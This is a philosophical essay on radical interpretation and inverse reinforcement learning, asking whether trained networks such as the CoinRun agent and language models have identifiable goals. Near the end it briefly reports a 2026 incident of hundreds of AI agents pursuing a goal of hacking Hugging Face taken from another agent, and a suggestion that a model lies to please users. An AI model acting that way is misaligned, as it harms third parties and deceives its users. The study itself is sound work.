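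The crude and improved versions can lead to opposite conclusions about what an agent wants. Suppose that in the fork example the coin is now hidden on the left, but it was on the right at nine of the last ten forks, and the agent saw where it was each time. The agent turns left. An interpreter who follows the crude version knows that the coin is on the left, ascribes the same belief to the agent, and concludes that the agent wants the coin. An interpreter who follows the improved version ascribes the credence we would have after seeing those ten forks, about 0.9 that the coin is on the right, and concludes that the agent is avoiding the coin.

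The interpreter may hesitate, because charity applies to desires as well as beliefs, and most people like coins. She then has to weigh an odd belief against an odd desire, or suppose that the agent blundered. Lewis expected such compromises and accepted that different ways of making them could leave some of Karl's attitudes indeterminate.

Four constraints concern Karl's language. If one of his sentences means that a lion is present, the Principle of Truthfulness requires him to want to utter it only when there is a lion, and to expect the same of the people he talks to. The Principle of Generativity requires the meanings of all his sentences to follow from a finite and fairly simple set of rules. The Manifestation Principle requires that Karl normally be disposed to say what he believes, unless he has a reason for secrecy or deception. The Triangle Principle requires his beliefs and desires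 to be the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

Lewis complained that Davidson's method makes too little use of what people do when they are not speaking. Lewis's own method treats speech as one kind of behaviour among others, so an interpreter could in principle apply it to an agent that never speaks, such as the one in CoinRun. Davidson would not have tried to interpret such an agent, because he thought that only creatures that communicate with others have beliefs.

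### What Lewis's theory was not

Elliott argues that Lewis thought of beliefs and desires as real inner states that cause behaviour. On this reading, they count as beliefs and desires because they play, closely enough, the roles that everyday psychology describes, and the constraints spell out those roles. Elliott argues that many readers have misunderstood Lewis because they rely too heavily on the 1974 paper. They take him to say that Karl's beliefs and desires are, by definition, the ones that would make him as rational as possible given his evidence and behaviour.

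Everyday psychology does not expect people to be perfectly rational, and Lewis asked only for what Elliott calls near-enough rationality. An interpreter can therefore over-rationalise Karl by choosing an assignment on which he never slips when a more ordinary one has him slipping occasionally. So the bungler at the fork is harder to dismiss than the Rationalization Principle implies, because an agent can be near-enough rational and still blunder once, though not constantly.

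Lewis also thought that the interpreter should consider other humans as well as Karl. In his 1983 postscripts, he compares Karl to a mass-produced calculator in which a certain hardware state stores a number in a register. In a defective unit, that state may no longer have its usual effects, but we still say that the number is in the register because the state stores that number in calculators of that model. Similarly, Karl may desire fame even if nothing in his own behaviour suggests it, provided he is in a state that works as a desire for fame in humans generally.

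A trained network has no obvious equivalent of the calculator model. Its kind might include only exact copies of it, every network with the same design, or every network with similar training. Lewis admitted that if different choices of kind led to conflicting interpretations, the agent's attitudes would be indeterminate to that extent.

Elliott also objects to treating charity and rationalization as separate tests, one of Karl's beliefs against his evidence and the other of his actions against his attitudes. Karl may fear clowns even if he has never met one, because he would run away if he saw a red nose and silly shoes. Neither test would detect this fear if it used only his actual evidence and behaviour, so the interpreter has to ask how Karl would have acted on evidence he never received.

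Lewis's later work combined evidence and behaviour in what he called principles of fit. An assignment of beliefs and desires fits Karl, the person being interpreted, if, for every course of evidence he might receive, he would then do what maximises expected utility given his updated beliefs. Lewis expected that many assignments would fit equally well. He added "principles of humanity" to select those whose beliefs and desires would be reasonable for someone who had lived Karl's life.

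### Reasonable mistakes and knowledge

Richard Grandy proposed and named the "principle of humanity" in *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973) as an alternative to interpreting speakers as right. Under it, the interpreter should attribute beliefs and desires whose relations to each other and to the agent's surroundings are as similar to our own as possible. In practice, she ascribes the errors that we would make in the agent's place.

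Grandy imagines that Paul has just arrived at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man in front of him is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher. The only person drinking a martini is a philosopher out in the garden, whom Paul has never seen. An interpreter who only tried to make Paul's beliefs true would take him to be talking about the man in the garden. Grandy's interpreter takes him to be talking about the man in front of him, and to be wrong about both the drink and the profession. Someone in Paul's position might mistake the water for a martini, but would have no beliefs about who is in the garden.

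Williamson reaches the same verdict for a different reason. In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), he proposes knowledge maximisation, the principle that the correct interpretation attributes the most knowledge to the agent. Paul can know things about the man in front of him, such as that he is holding a glass, but he can't know anything about the man in the garden. An interpretation is therefore no better for giving Paul a belief about the man in the garden that happens to be true.

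Knowledge maximisation and humanity support different interpretations when the agent's whole environment is deceptive. Philosophers often imagine a brain in a vat, which a computer stimulates so that it has experiences just like ours. An interpreter following humanity would attribute to the brain our ordinary beliefs about trees and tables, most of them false. Knowledge maximisation pushes the interpreter towards taking its "tree" thoughts to be about states of the computer, which it could know about. Siantonas thinks the natural verdict is that the brain is badly mistaken. To reach that verdict, he proposes that the interpreter look for the assignment on which the agent has the best dispositions to acquire knowledge, whether or not it actually acquires any. Someone who reads the station timetable has a better disposition than someone who eavesdrops on the staff, even on a day when the timetable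 is wrong.

A principle about knowledge is also of limited use to anyone interested in goals, because it covers only beliefs. At the fork, with the coin hidden, neither the seeker nor the avoider knows where the coin is, so the principle gives no reason to prefer either. Siantonas defends this focus by arguing that actions are evidence of what an agent believes, and that facts about belief then settle what its thoughts are about. That may be enough for a theory of meaning, but an engineer trying to tell whether a network is seeking the coin also needs a principle about wants.

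### The saucer of mud

An interpreter needs some principle about what people believe or want, because requiring only structural rationality does not rule out perverse desires. Structural rationality is consistency among an agent's own attitudes, whatever their content. A structurally rational agent has coherent credences, updates them on its evidence, and maximises expected utility. An agent with perverse desires can meet this standard if the interpreter attributes matching beliefs to it.

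Elizabeth Anscombe gave the classic example of a perverse desire in *Intention* (1957). She argued that someone who claims to want a saucer of mud must be able to say what is desirable about having one. He might want it for a pottery class, or because it reminds him of a river. If he wants it for no reason, we don't understand him. Lewis later used the example for the same purpose, and Elliott quotes his remark that "a bedrock craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible".

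Suppose Karl gets up every morning and makes tea. On the ordinary assignment, tea has utility 1 and no tea has utility 0. Karl's credence that he will get tea is 0.95 if he fills the kettle and 0.02 if he goes back to bed, so those are the expected utilities of the two actions. On the perverse assignment, Karl doesn't care about tea. He wants there to be a saucer of mud on a distant planet, and he is certain that one appears there if and only if he drinks his tea. His credence in the mud therefore always equals his credence in the tea, and the two actions have the same expected utilities as before.

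The two assignments predict the same actions from Karl whatever evidence he gets. If he finds that the kettle is broken, his credence in tea falls, and his credence in mud falls by the same amount. He will never see the planet, so nothing he observes can change his certainty about the link. The perverse assignment therefore satisfies both the Rationalization Principle and Lewis's stricter principle of fit.

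Substantive rationality means believing what the evidence supports and having intelligible desires. It rules out the perverse assignment on both counts. Karl has no evidence that tea produces mud on other planets, and an inductive method that made him certain of it would be nothing like ours. Even if he had such evidence, a basic desire for distant mud would make no sense to us.

The principle of charity needs a standard for desires as well as beliefs. Lewis gives the example of wanting a long life unless one was born on a Monday, in which case one wants a life lasting an even number of weeks. If Karl was born on a Tuesday and is sure of it, this desire leads to the same choices as an ordinary desire for a long life. All his beliefs may be true and well supported, so the interpreter can reject this desire only because nobody could be expected to have it.

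### The bubble

J. Robert G. Williams discusses a less obviously silly rival, the bubble interpretation, in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020). On this interpretation, all of Karl's attitudes concern his immediate surroundings. His only belief about distant cities is that they do not exist, and he wants nothing for the people in them.

An interpreter can construct such an assignment from any ordinary one. The interpreter draws a bubble around Karl large enough to contain everything that ever reaches his senses and every movement he makes. For each possible history of the bubble, the ordinary assignment gives some credence to each way the rest of the world might be. The interpreter averages the utilities of those worlds, weighted by credence, and assigns the result to a world that contains the same bubble and nothing else. That world also receives their combined credence. Karl's expected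 utilities stay the same because all his actions and evidence lie inside the bubble, and averaging first over the outside world and then over bubble histories gives the same result as averaging over everything at once.

Suppose Karl posts a letter to his sister in Sydney. On the ordinary assignment, the letter is worth 10 to him if it reaches her and 0 if it does not, and his credence that it will arrive is 0.9, so posting it is worth 9. He also expects her to telephone and thank him for half of the letters that arrive. On the bubble assignment, Karl has no sister. A posted letter followed by a thankful voice on the telephone is worth 10 to him, and one followed by silence is worth about 8.2. His credence that he will hear the voice is 0.45, so posting is again worth 9.

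An interpreter who insisted on true beliefs would reject this assignment because Sydney exists. On Williams's own theory, as Siantonas summarises it, the correct interpretation is instead the one that makes an agent's actions most substantively rational in light of their experiences. Karl's experiences support the existence of a world beyond the bubble. Trains come into view, letters arrive with foreign stamps, and voices on the telephone know things he didn't tell them. To dismiss this evidence, he would have to be certain from the start that the world stops where his senses do. His desires would also be strange, since he would value posting letters while being sure that nobody could receive them.

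This seems to be the better explanation of what is wrong with the bubble interpretation, because it also gives a sensible result for the brain in a vat. Sydney may not exist in the brain's world, but the brain has the same evidence for Sydney as we do, so an interpreter should attribute the same belief to it. But the explanation relies on a standard for what evidence supports, and Siantonas complains that Williams leaves much of that standard unspecified.

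### Can an interpreter do without charity?

McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, argues that ascribing beliefs does not require charity. This is perhaps easiest to accept for relational beliefs, which are beliefs about a particular thing. If a walker in the mist mistakes a goat for a boulder, we can say he has a belief about the goat, even though almost everything he thinks about it is false. McGinn extends the point to notional beliefs, where the interpreter must also identify the concepts the believer uses.

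McGinn argues by reductio that interpretation cannot require charity. If interpreters had to find people mostly right, nobody could be mostly wrong, and the traditional sceptical worry that we are deceived about the external world or other minds could not even arise. But it obviously does arise. McGinn suggests that the interpreter should first work out what perceptual experiences the subject has, and ascribe beliefs and meanings on that basis.

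Davidson would have denied that the conclusion is absurd. He tried to use his account of interpretation to refute scepticism, and held that belief is by its nature mostly true. A reader who finds that too easy can still keep a principle of charity that requires the interpreter to attribute reasonable beliefs instead of true ones. The brain in a vat then has beliefs that are mostly reasonable but mostly false, and the sceptic's question remains open. McGinn's reductio is therefore a good objection to the correspondence part of Davidson's charity, but it does not apply to Grandy's principle or Lewis's improved version.

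McGinn's own method also seems to need some charity. We can infer from the walker's experience as of a boulder that he believes there is a boulder only if we assume that he tends to believe what his experience supports. Lewis would add that we cannot identify the experience first. On Elliott's reading, a state that round things normally cause is a poor candidate for an experience of something round if it never leads to the beliefs and actions we would expect from someone who had seen one. The interpreter therefore has to identify experiences, beliefs and desires together.

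Another common complaint is that charity projects the interpreter onto the agent. She assumes that he shares her beliefs and values, and then finds a person much like herself. Lewis anticipated the complaint that his standard of what Karl ought to believe is only our opinion, and replied, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" His improved version of charity also projects much less than the crude one, because only the inductive method and the basic values have to be similar. Karl may disagree with us about almost everything else if his evidence has been different enough. Jackman (2003), in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, goes further and argues that a version of Wilson's principle follows from how interpreting others is connected with interpreting ourselves.

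These replies show that some projection is harmless, but not that it will succeed. Ellis objects that Davidson assumes minds are interpretable. Davidson says that interpretation could never have begun if speaker and interpreter did not largely agree, but this applies to minds in general only if every mind can be interpreted. Ellis finds no independent argument for that in Davidson's work.

Lewis gives a partial answer by separating a definition from an empirical claim. By definition, a system of beliefs and desires more or less conforms to the constraints. The empirical claim is that nearly every human being has such a system. Lewis thought this claim so well confirmed that we take it for granted. His evidence was our long experience of one another, and we have no comparable experience of trained networks.

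### What charity assumes about its object

Charity assumes that the interpreter has access to the subject's evidence. Davidson's interpreter can see the rabbit that the speaker sees, and Lewis's interpreter knows everything that has ever reached Karl's senses. Engineers can record every input that a network receives, but a record of the pixels does not show what the network took them to be evidence of. For example, a person in the CoinRun agent's position would have noticed the coin, but the agent may not have.

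The principle also assumes that the interpreter and the agent share concepts. To ask what we would believe in the agent's place, we have to describe the agent's situation in terms it could also use. Davidson thought that a scheme of concepts wholly unlike ours was impossible, so he saw little risk in this assumption.

An interpreter also relies heavily on sharing a way of life with the person being interpreted. An interpreter can guess that Karl wants tea because Karl, like the interpreter, needs food and sleep, grew up among other people, and talks to people who expect him to tell the truth. A language model learns from the writing of people who live this way, so it uses our words for hunger and tiredness, but it does not eat or sleep.

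Finally, charity assumes that the agent's basic wants are intelligible to us, and this assumption could most easily mislead someone interpreting a network. Langosco and colleagues concluded that their agent had the goal of moving right. In a person, a basic desire to be further to the right would be barely intelligible, and we would look for some other explanation of why he ran past the coin and stayed at the wall. The goal is quite believable in a network that collected all its rewards at the right-hand end of a level. So although the assumption gives the correct answer about Karl's tea, it could lead an interpreter to misidentify the network's goal.

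An interpreter could try to repair the principle by asking which goals are intelligible given the network's training. Lewis allowed that training affects basic values, but said that common sense does not tell us exactly how. He said the interpreter should idealise those effects away and apply charity less strictly. But the effects of training on a network's values are what its engineers want to know.

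## Can simplicity or more data replace the assumption of rationality?

An interpreter who applies charity to a network relies on expectations formed among people, which may be wrong. She could instead record as much of the network's behaviour as possible and, without assuming that it is rational, accept the simplest combination of goals and errors that fits the record, much as scientists prefer the simplest theory that fits their data. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this method cannot determine what an agent wants, however much of its behaviour the interpreter has seen.

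Their paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys this field and a similar one in economics, and explains that both assume people act to maximise expected reward. The assumption can be useful. One project described in the survey inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. Armstrong and Mindermann also had human preferences in mind, but their mathematics applies to anything that has a policy.

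### Splitting a policy into planner and reward

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent by a pair (*p*, *R*). The reward function *R* assigns a number between −1 and 1 to every action in every state. The planner *p* turns any reward function into a policy. The pair is a decomposition of the agent's policy π if *p*(*R*) = π.

Suppose the agent now passes the fork many times, with the coin in plain view, sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. There are two states, "coin left" and "coin right", and two actions, turning left and turning right. The agent turns left in both states. One sensible explanation is that it wants the coin but assumes the coin is always on the left. The reward function is then 1 for turning towards the coin and 0 for turning away. In both states, the planner chooses the turn that would earn more if the coin were on the left. That is always a left turn, so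 this planner and reward function together are a decomposition of the policy.

The interpreter in the paper knows the agent's complete policy, including what it would do in states it never reaches, and knows exactly how the environment works. She can already predict everything the agent does, so she would learn nothing by watching it for longer.

### Every reward function fits every policy

The first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = π. To prove this, let *p* be the planner that returns π for every reward function.

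Excluding a planner that ignores the reward function, on the grounds that it is hardly a planner, doesn't help. Another planner returns π given *R* and the best possible policy given any other reward function. It responds to rewards, usually very well, and still fits the agent's behaviour.

Watching the agent in other environments can't replace the assumption of rationality either. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers an observer who can choose the environments, like a psychologist who rearranges a maze between runs. This narrows down the agent's goals if the agent always acts optimally. But if the planner is unknown, the agent's behavior across all the mazes is compatible with any goal, because the planner may be one that produces that behavior regardless of the goal.

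Armstrong and Mindermann also ask how much harm this ignorance could do. Imagine a helper who has to act on the agent's behalf. The regret of the helper's policy is the most reward that any policy could expect, minus the reward that the helper's policy can expect. The paper takes over a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved in 2017. Whatever policy π the helper follows,

max over *R* of Reg(π, *R*) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and *R* of Reg(π′, *R*).

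So there is always some reward function on which the helper's regret is at least half the worst possible regret on any reward function. For example, in a single visit to the fork, the worst possible regret is 2, from taking a turn worth −1 when the other was worth 1. If the helper turns left with probability *q*, its regret is 2*q* when left is the bad turn and 2(1 − *q*) when right is. One of these is always at least 1, half the maximum, so the helper can do no better than toss a fair coin. The agent's policy rules out no reward function, so no amount of observing it improves the helper's guarantee.

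### The simplest explanations

Theorems like this, called no-free-lunch results, show that no method beats any other if we assume nothing about the problem. Researchers usually get around them by preferring simple hypotheses. A planner that ignores its reward function looks contrived, so we might expect Occam's razor to rule it out.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. They construct three pairs of a planner and a reward function that fit any policy π but are useless for learning what the agent wants. The indifferent planner always returns π, and its reward function is zero everywhere. The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and its reward function gives 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else. The anti-greedy planner takes the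 action with the lowest immediate reward, and its reward function is the negative of the greedy planner's.

If a planner *p* and a reward function *R* together fit the policy, their negatives also fit it. Let −*p* be the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(−(−*R*)) = *p*(*R*), so (−*p*, −*R*) produces the same policy as (*p*, *R*).

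| Pair | Coin left: reward for left, right | Coin right: reward for left, right | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken seeker | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | assumes the coin is on the left, takes the higher reward |
| Reversed seeker | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | assumes the coin is on the left, takes the lower reward |
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | turns left whatever the reward |
| Greedy | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | takes the higher reward |
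| Anti-greedy | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | takes the lower reward |

All five planners turn left in both states. With so few states, we can understand the greedy pair as an agent that simply enjoys turning left. In a full game such as CoinRun, the same construction would reward the agent for pressing whichever buttons it presses in each possible situation. This differs from the goal of moving right, which Langosco and colleagues attributed to their agent, because a planner with that goal still has to work out when to jump.

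The three constructed pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest pair that fits the policy. The shortest program for a pair that fits the policy becomes a program for the policy itself with one short extra instruction, which applies the planner to the reward function. Another short instruction turns the policy into one of the three pairs, for example by using a planner that always returns the policy and setting the reward to zero. If the two instructions have total length *c*, the program for the constructed pair is at most *c* longer than the shortest program for any pair that fits the policy. Reversing a pair also takes only a short instruction, so a pair and its reversal have nearly the same complexity.

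This argument works only if *c* is small, and the size of *c* depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the mistaken seeker and every other pair takes a million symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language reasonable if it can express these few operations briefly, and they admit that what makes a language reasonable in general is an open question. Assuming that the language is reasonable in their sense seems modest, since in most languages a short loop can find the action with the highest reward.

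Other measures of simplicity don't do much better. Counting computing time as well as length doesn't help exclude the indifferent pair, which runs as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs. But one could get around this requirement by dividing the states into two groups and using the indifferent pair in one and the greedy pair in the other.

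### Is the sensible explanation more complex?

It doesn't follow that Occam's razor would favour one of these pairs. Suppose the mistaken seeker were the shortest pair of all and the indifferent pair were 50 bits longer. A common formal version of the razor halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit, so it would favour the mistaken seeker by 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion, to one. The razor fails only if the sensible pair is appreciably longer than the shortest one. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and their arguments are mostly qualitative.

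The first is that human irrationality is complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair has to specify how strong such effects are in every situation, including why the effect in this experiment seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The constructed pairs contain no such detail. The agent makes no mistakes on the indifferent and greedy pairs, and it makes the same mistake at every step on the anti-greedy pair.

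They also argue that judgements about what is rational vary too much to be contained in the policy. American and Indian subjects explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people changed their minds about which choices were rational after hearing an argument. Finally, people have looked for a simple account of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

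None of this quite establishes the conjecture. It shows that the sensible pair is complex, but a human's policy is complex too, and the conjecture depends on which needs the longer program. The shortest program for the policy might work by applying a sensible planner to a sensible reward function. Since the three constructed pairs are built from the policy, they would then have to include that program and would be slightly longer than the sensible pair. The formal results are all consistent with this possibility.

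The argument may also prove too much, because a similar argument would imply that Occam's razor is no use in physics, a conclusion few people accept. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and one can construct useless pairs of those as well, such as an empty initial state with a law that lists everything that ever happens.

The comparison with physics is weaker than it looks. Physicists want to predict events, including the results of experiments that nobody has run. The interpreter already has the complete policy, so splitting it into a planner and a reward adds nothing to her predictions. A physical law with two minus signs that cancel makes the same predictions as the law without them, and it doesn't matter which version is true. The mistaken seeker and its reversal also make the same predictions, but they assign the agent opposite goals, and the agent's goals are what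 the interpreter wants to know.

The other objection is harder to dismiss. A sensible pair shows which of the agent's actions are mistakes, and a policy alone does not. But if there were a simple way to work out the mistakes from the policy, the sensible pair might still be the shortest. The fact that nobody has found one is only weak evidence that none exists, so the conjecture is open. Even if it is false, the first theorem stands and reversal remains a problem. Changing "higher" to "lower" in the planner and switching the signs of the rewards adds almost nothing to a pair's length, so whether a pair or its reversal is shorter may depend on arbitrary details of the programming language.

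### False beliefs inside the planner

Armstrong and Mindermann list false beliefs among the human limitations that make people depart from rationality. Their formalism doesn't represent beliefs separately, so the planner has to include them, as it does for the mistaken seeker. An interpreter who leaves the planner undetermined therefore leaves the agent's beliefs undetermined too.

An appendix to the paper shows how this works with a rational agent. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. She would lose only if Bob held two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think she will probably win, given the cards, or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and think he probably will, given his confidence. The two reward functions are negatives of each other, but Alice is rational under both because her beliefs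 also differ. The case is like that of the seeker and the avoider at the fork.

Researchers can take beliefs out of the planner and treat them as a separate unknown. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) distinguishes the agent's reward function, its belief about the effects of its actions, and their actual effects. This separation is clearer, but the interpreter then has to identify the agent's belief correctly.

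Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that if an interpreter is even slightly wrong about what effects the agent expects its actions to have, the standard methods for inferring the agent's reward function cannot guarantee an error below 0.5. Their scale runs from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the inferred and true reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 0.5 means that the two are nearly unrelated.

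The fork shows how a small mistake can have this effect. The agent's choice there depended on (2*p* − 1)*u*, where *p* is its credence that the coin is on the left and *u* is the coin's utility. If the agent's credence is 0.51 but the interpreter attributes 0.49, the sign of 2*p* − 1 changes. To explain the same choice, she has to change the sign of *u* as well, so she mistakes an agent that wants the coin for one that wants to avoid it.

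These are worst cases, and Skalse and Abate note that restricting the set of reward functions might avoid some of them, provided the true one is still included. They also report that the usual model of a noisily rational agent, which takes better actions more often, tolerates any mistake about how often the agent errs at random. It does not tolerate similar mistakes about what the agent believes.

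### Learning an agent's biases from data

Because choosing a model of the agent's errors is so risky, a program could try to learn the errors from data instead. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tests this idea. It gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A program that treats errors as random noise can't tell whether he underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

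Simulated agents moved around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents planned perfectly, some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. A neural network modelled how the agents planned and was trained to fit their behaviour.

Shah and colleagues knew about the first theorem, so they added the assumption that an agent plans in the same way in similar environments. This is not enough, because a planner that always seeks the lowest reward is just as consistent as one that seeks the highest. They therefore also assumed either that the program knew the agent's rewards in some tasks, or that the agent was close to optimal. When they assumed the agent was close to optimal, they first trained the planner to imitate an optimal agent and then let it adapt.

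The table shows how much reward an optimal planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum and averaged over all the simulated agents. It also shows how accurately the program predicted an optimal agent's moves after the grid's walls changed.

| Source of the planner | Reward earned (%) | Moves predicted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed to be optimal | 67.0 | 61.3 |
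| Assumed to be noisily rational | 79.7 | 59.8 |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5 | 62.0 |
| Learned, starting from near-optimal | 86.4 | 63.6 |
| Learned, with no such start | 2.6 | 72.4 |

The last row shows most clearly that a program can predict more accurately without having found the right goals, which the first theorem would lead one to expect. Without the near-optimal start, the program predicted the agent's moves better than any of the others, but the rewards it inferred were almost worthless.

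Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network was a poor substitute for exact planning. When the agent was optimal, an exact model of it recovered 98.1 percent of the maximum reward, compared with about 87 percent for the learned planners. Shah and colleagues concluded that interpreters would need both data and knowledge of particular human biases, at least for the foreseeable future.

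Later work has supported the second half of that advice. *Human irrationality* (2021) even finds that a bias can make an agent's goals easier to infer if the interpreter models it correctly. In one example, a rational agent moves away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so its behaviour doesn't show which one it prefers. An optimistic agent risks heading for the larger reward. But Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that anyone will ever have a completely error-free model of human behaviour.

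Learning from data doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because it works only when the program is given some information about how rational the agent is or what the agent wants. We often have that information about people, but to know a network's goals in some tasks, we would need to have already solved the problem for those tasks.

### Weights and training history

The theorem assumes that the interpreter has only the policy. Engineers also have the network's weights and a record of its training, so the theorem does not show that they must fail.

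Armstrong and Mindermann make this point themselves with two short programs that Alice might be running. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Both programs call in this hand, but anyone who could read them would know what Alice wanted. This works, they add, only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents that, and the variables in a trained network have no labels.

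The training history helps in a different way, by showing what evidence the network has had, which Lewis's version of charity requires the interpreter to know. But it doesn't identify the goal on its own, because training also turns a reward function into a policy and so counts as a planner. For any network trained by reinforcement learning, the training process paired with the training reward fits the finished policy exactly, however badly the network turned out. The CoinRun agents' training record is compatible with two decompositions. In the one just described, they want the coin, and their planner is a learning process that only ever encountered coins at the far right. In the other, they want to move right and plan competently.

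*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) examines what an observer can infer about an agent's preferences by watching it learn. This might be more informative than studying the finished policy, since the agent's early mistakes could show what it was trying to do. The agent is assumed to be a no-regret learner, one whose average shortfall from the best choice in hindsight shrinks towards zero. In general, the observer can find out only which action the agent prefers in each state, not how it ranks the others. To learn more, she needs a further assumption, such as noisy rationality. Even this result assumes that the agent is learning to satisfy its own preferences, whereas a network's training reward need not be its goal.

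### Normative assumptions and charity

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an interpreter needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about the planner or the reward function that cannot be deduced from observation. They compare this to David Hume's claim that nobody can infer what ought to be from what is without a further premise. People constantly judge what others want and when they are irrational, and these judgements often agree. Since the theorem also applies to human observers, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from watching behaviour.

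The principle of charity is an assumption of this kind, and it excludes most of the pairs in the table when the agent is a person. Someone who wanted nothing, or who wanted only to do whatever he was about to do, would be as hard to understand as Anscombe's man who wants a saucer of mud. The theorem supports the view of Davidson and Lewis that behaviour cannot settle an agent's attitudes without a principle like charity.

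The two ideas differ in purpose. A follow-up post, *preferences as an instinctive stance*, contrasts its "preference stance" with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". Taking the intentional stance means treating an object as a rational agent in order to predict what it will do, while the preference stance is meant for finding out what people prefer so that someone can satisfy those preferences. For Lewis, charity is also part of what it means to have beliefs and desires, which gives him an answer to the reversed pairs. A desire for coins is, roughly, a state that tends to make an agent get coins when its beliefs are true, so calling a state a desire for coins misuses the word "desire" if the state reliably makes a well-informed agent avoid them. This answer works less well the more often the agent fails. If an agent with true beliefs gets the coin only half the time, neither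 description fits better.

Normative assumptions can also be more specific than charity. Charity implies that an agent is largely rational but doesn't specify when it is irrational. An interpreter could assume, for example, that paying more for chocolate because of the digits in one's social security number is an error, but paying more because it tastes better is not. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions would be enough for an interpreter to infer the rest from data.

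It is much less clear which assumptions would suit a network. Armstrong and Mindermann call a decomposition reasonable if it agrees with human judgements about rationality, and those judgements are about humans. The indifferent planner with zero reward is an absurd description of a person, but it would be a good description of a machine that follows fixed rules and has no goals. An interpreter who rules it out for a network has already assumed that the network has goals.

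## Do trained networks behave coherently enough to be interpreted?

No experiment can refute the suggestion that a network, like the indifferent planner, has no goals, because that description fits any behaviour. But if one small set of beliefs and goals fits a network's choices in thousands of situations, it would be unreasonable to ignore that set, because it lets us predict choices nobody has observed yet. Most of the evidence comes from language models, and for these it matters exactly what the interpreter is interpreting.

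### Weights, conversations, characters and agents

A language model's weights are the same in every conversation. A single conversation, often called an instance, consists of those weights and the text so far. Developers train the model to play a particular character, usually a helpful assistant, and users can prompt it to play others. Engineers also build agents around models by adding instructions, tools such as a web browser, and sometimes a memory.

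Suppose a model's answers favor playing chess over writing poetry in one conversation and the reverse in another. Whether this is incoherent depends on what the preferences are attributed to. If they belong to the weights, they contradict each other. If they belong to the instances, the difference is no more irrational than a difference in taste between two people. If they belong to the character, they conflict only if the same character gave both answers, which would not be the case if a user had asked the model to play a grandmaster in the first conversation. For an agent built around the model, remarks about poetry matter less than whether its actions over a long task serve the same end.

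In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) think this sensitivity to prompts may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. They sketch two replies. One is that each session creates a new agent, so the agent playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry. The other is that every session has the same underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, and the model lies when lying serves that goal.

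An interpreter can stretch either reply to explain any behavior. An agent that exists for only one answer can never contradict itself, but attributing beliefs to it doesn't help predict anything. If a model's only goal is to please its user, anything it says could fit that goal, unless the interpreter has independent evidence of what would please that user.

Experiments can help settle whether to attribute beliefs to a model's weights or to its individual instances. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, let a model reason about a case for a while, then generated several independent continuations from that point and compared their beliefs. They found that beliefs changed meaningfully during the reasoning, so it is sometimes useful to attribute a belief to one instance and not to the weights.

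The best evidence for lasting goals comes from agents built around models. Coding agents divide an objective into parts, write a plan, run tests and try again when the plan fails. According to Levine, by May 2026 AI systems could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled human around sixteen hours. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether such agents have lasting goals. They point out that an agent's objective comes from a user's prompt, that agents typically begin each session with no memory of the last, and that their behaviour may reflect a patchwork of training stages and instructions with no clear order of priority.

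The first of these points seems the weakest, since people also pursue goals that others have given them. Levine mentions an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents pursued the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. They had adopted the goal from another AI agent, not from a human.

### The intentional stance

Dennett contrasted the intentional stance with two other ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we predict a chess computer's next move by working out what happens in its circuits. From the design stance, we rely on our knowledge of its program and assume it works as intended. From the intentional stance, we suppose that it wants to win and knows the position, and we expect it to make a good move. Only the intentional stance is practical for the computer's opponent. Dennett held that any system whose behaviour we can reliably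 predict from the intentional stance has beliefs and desires.

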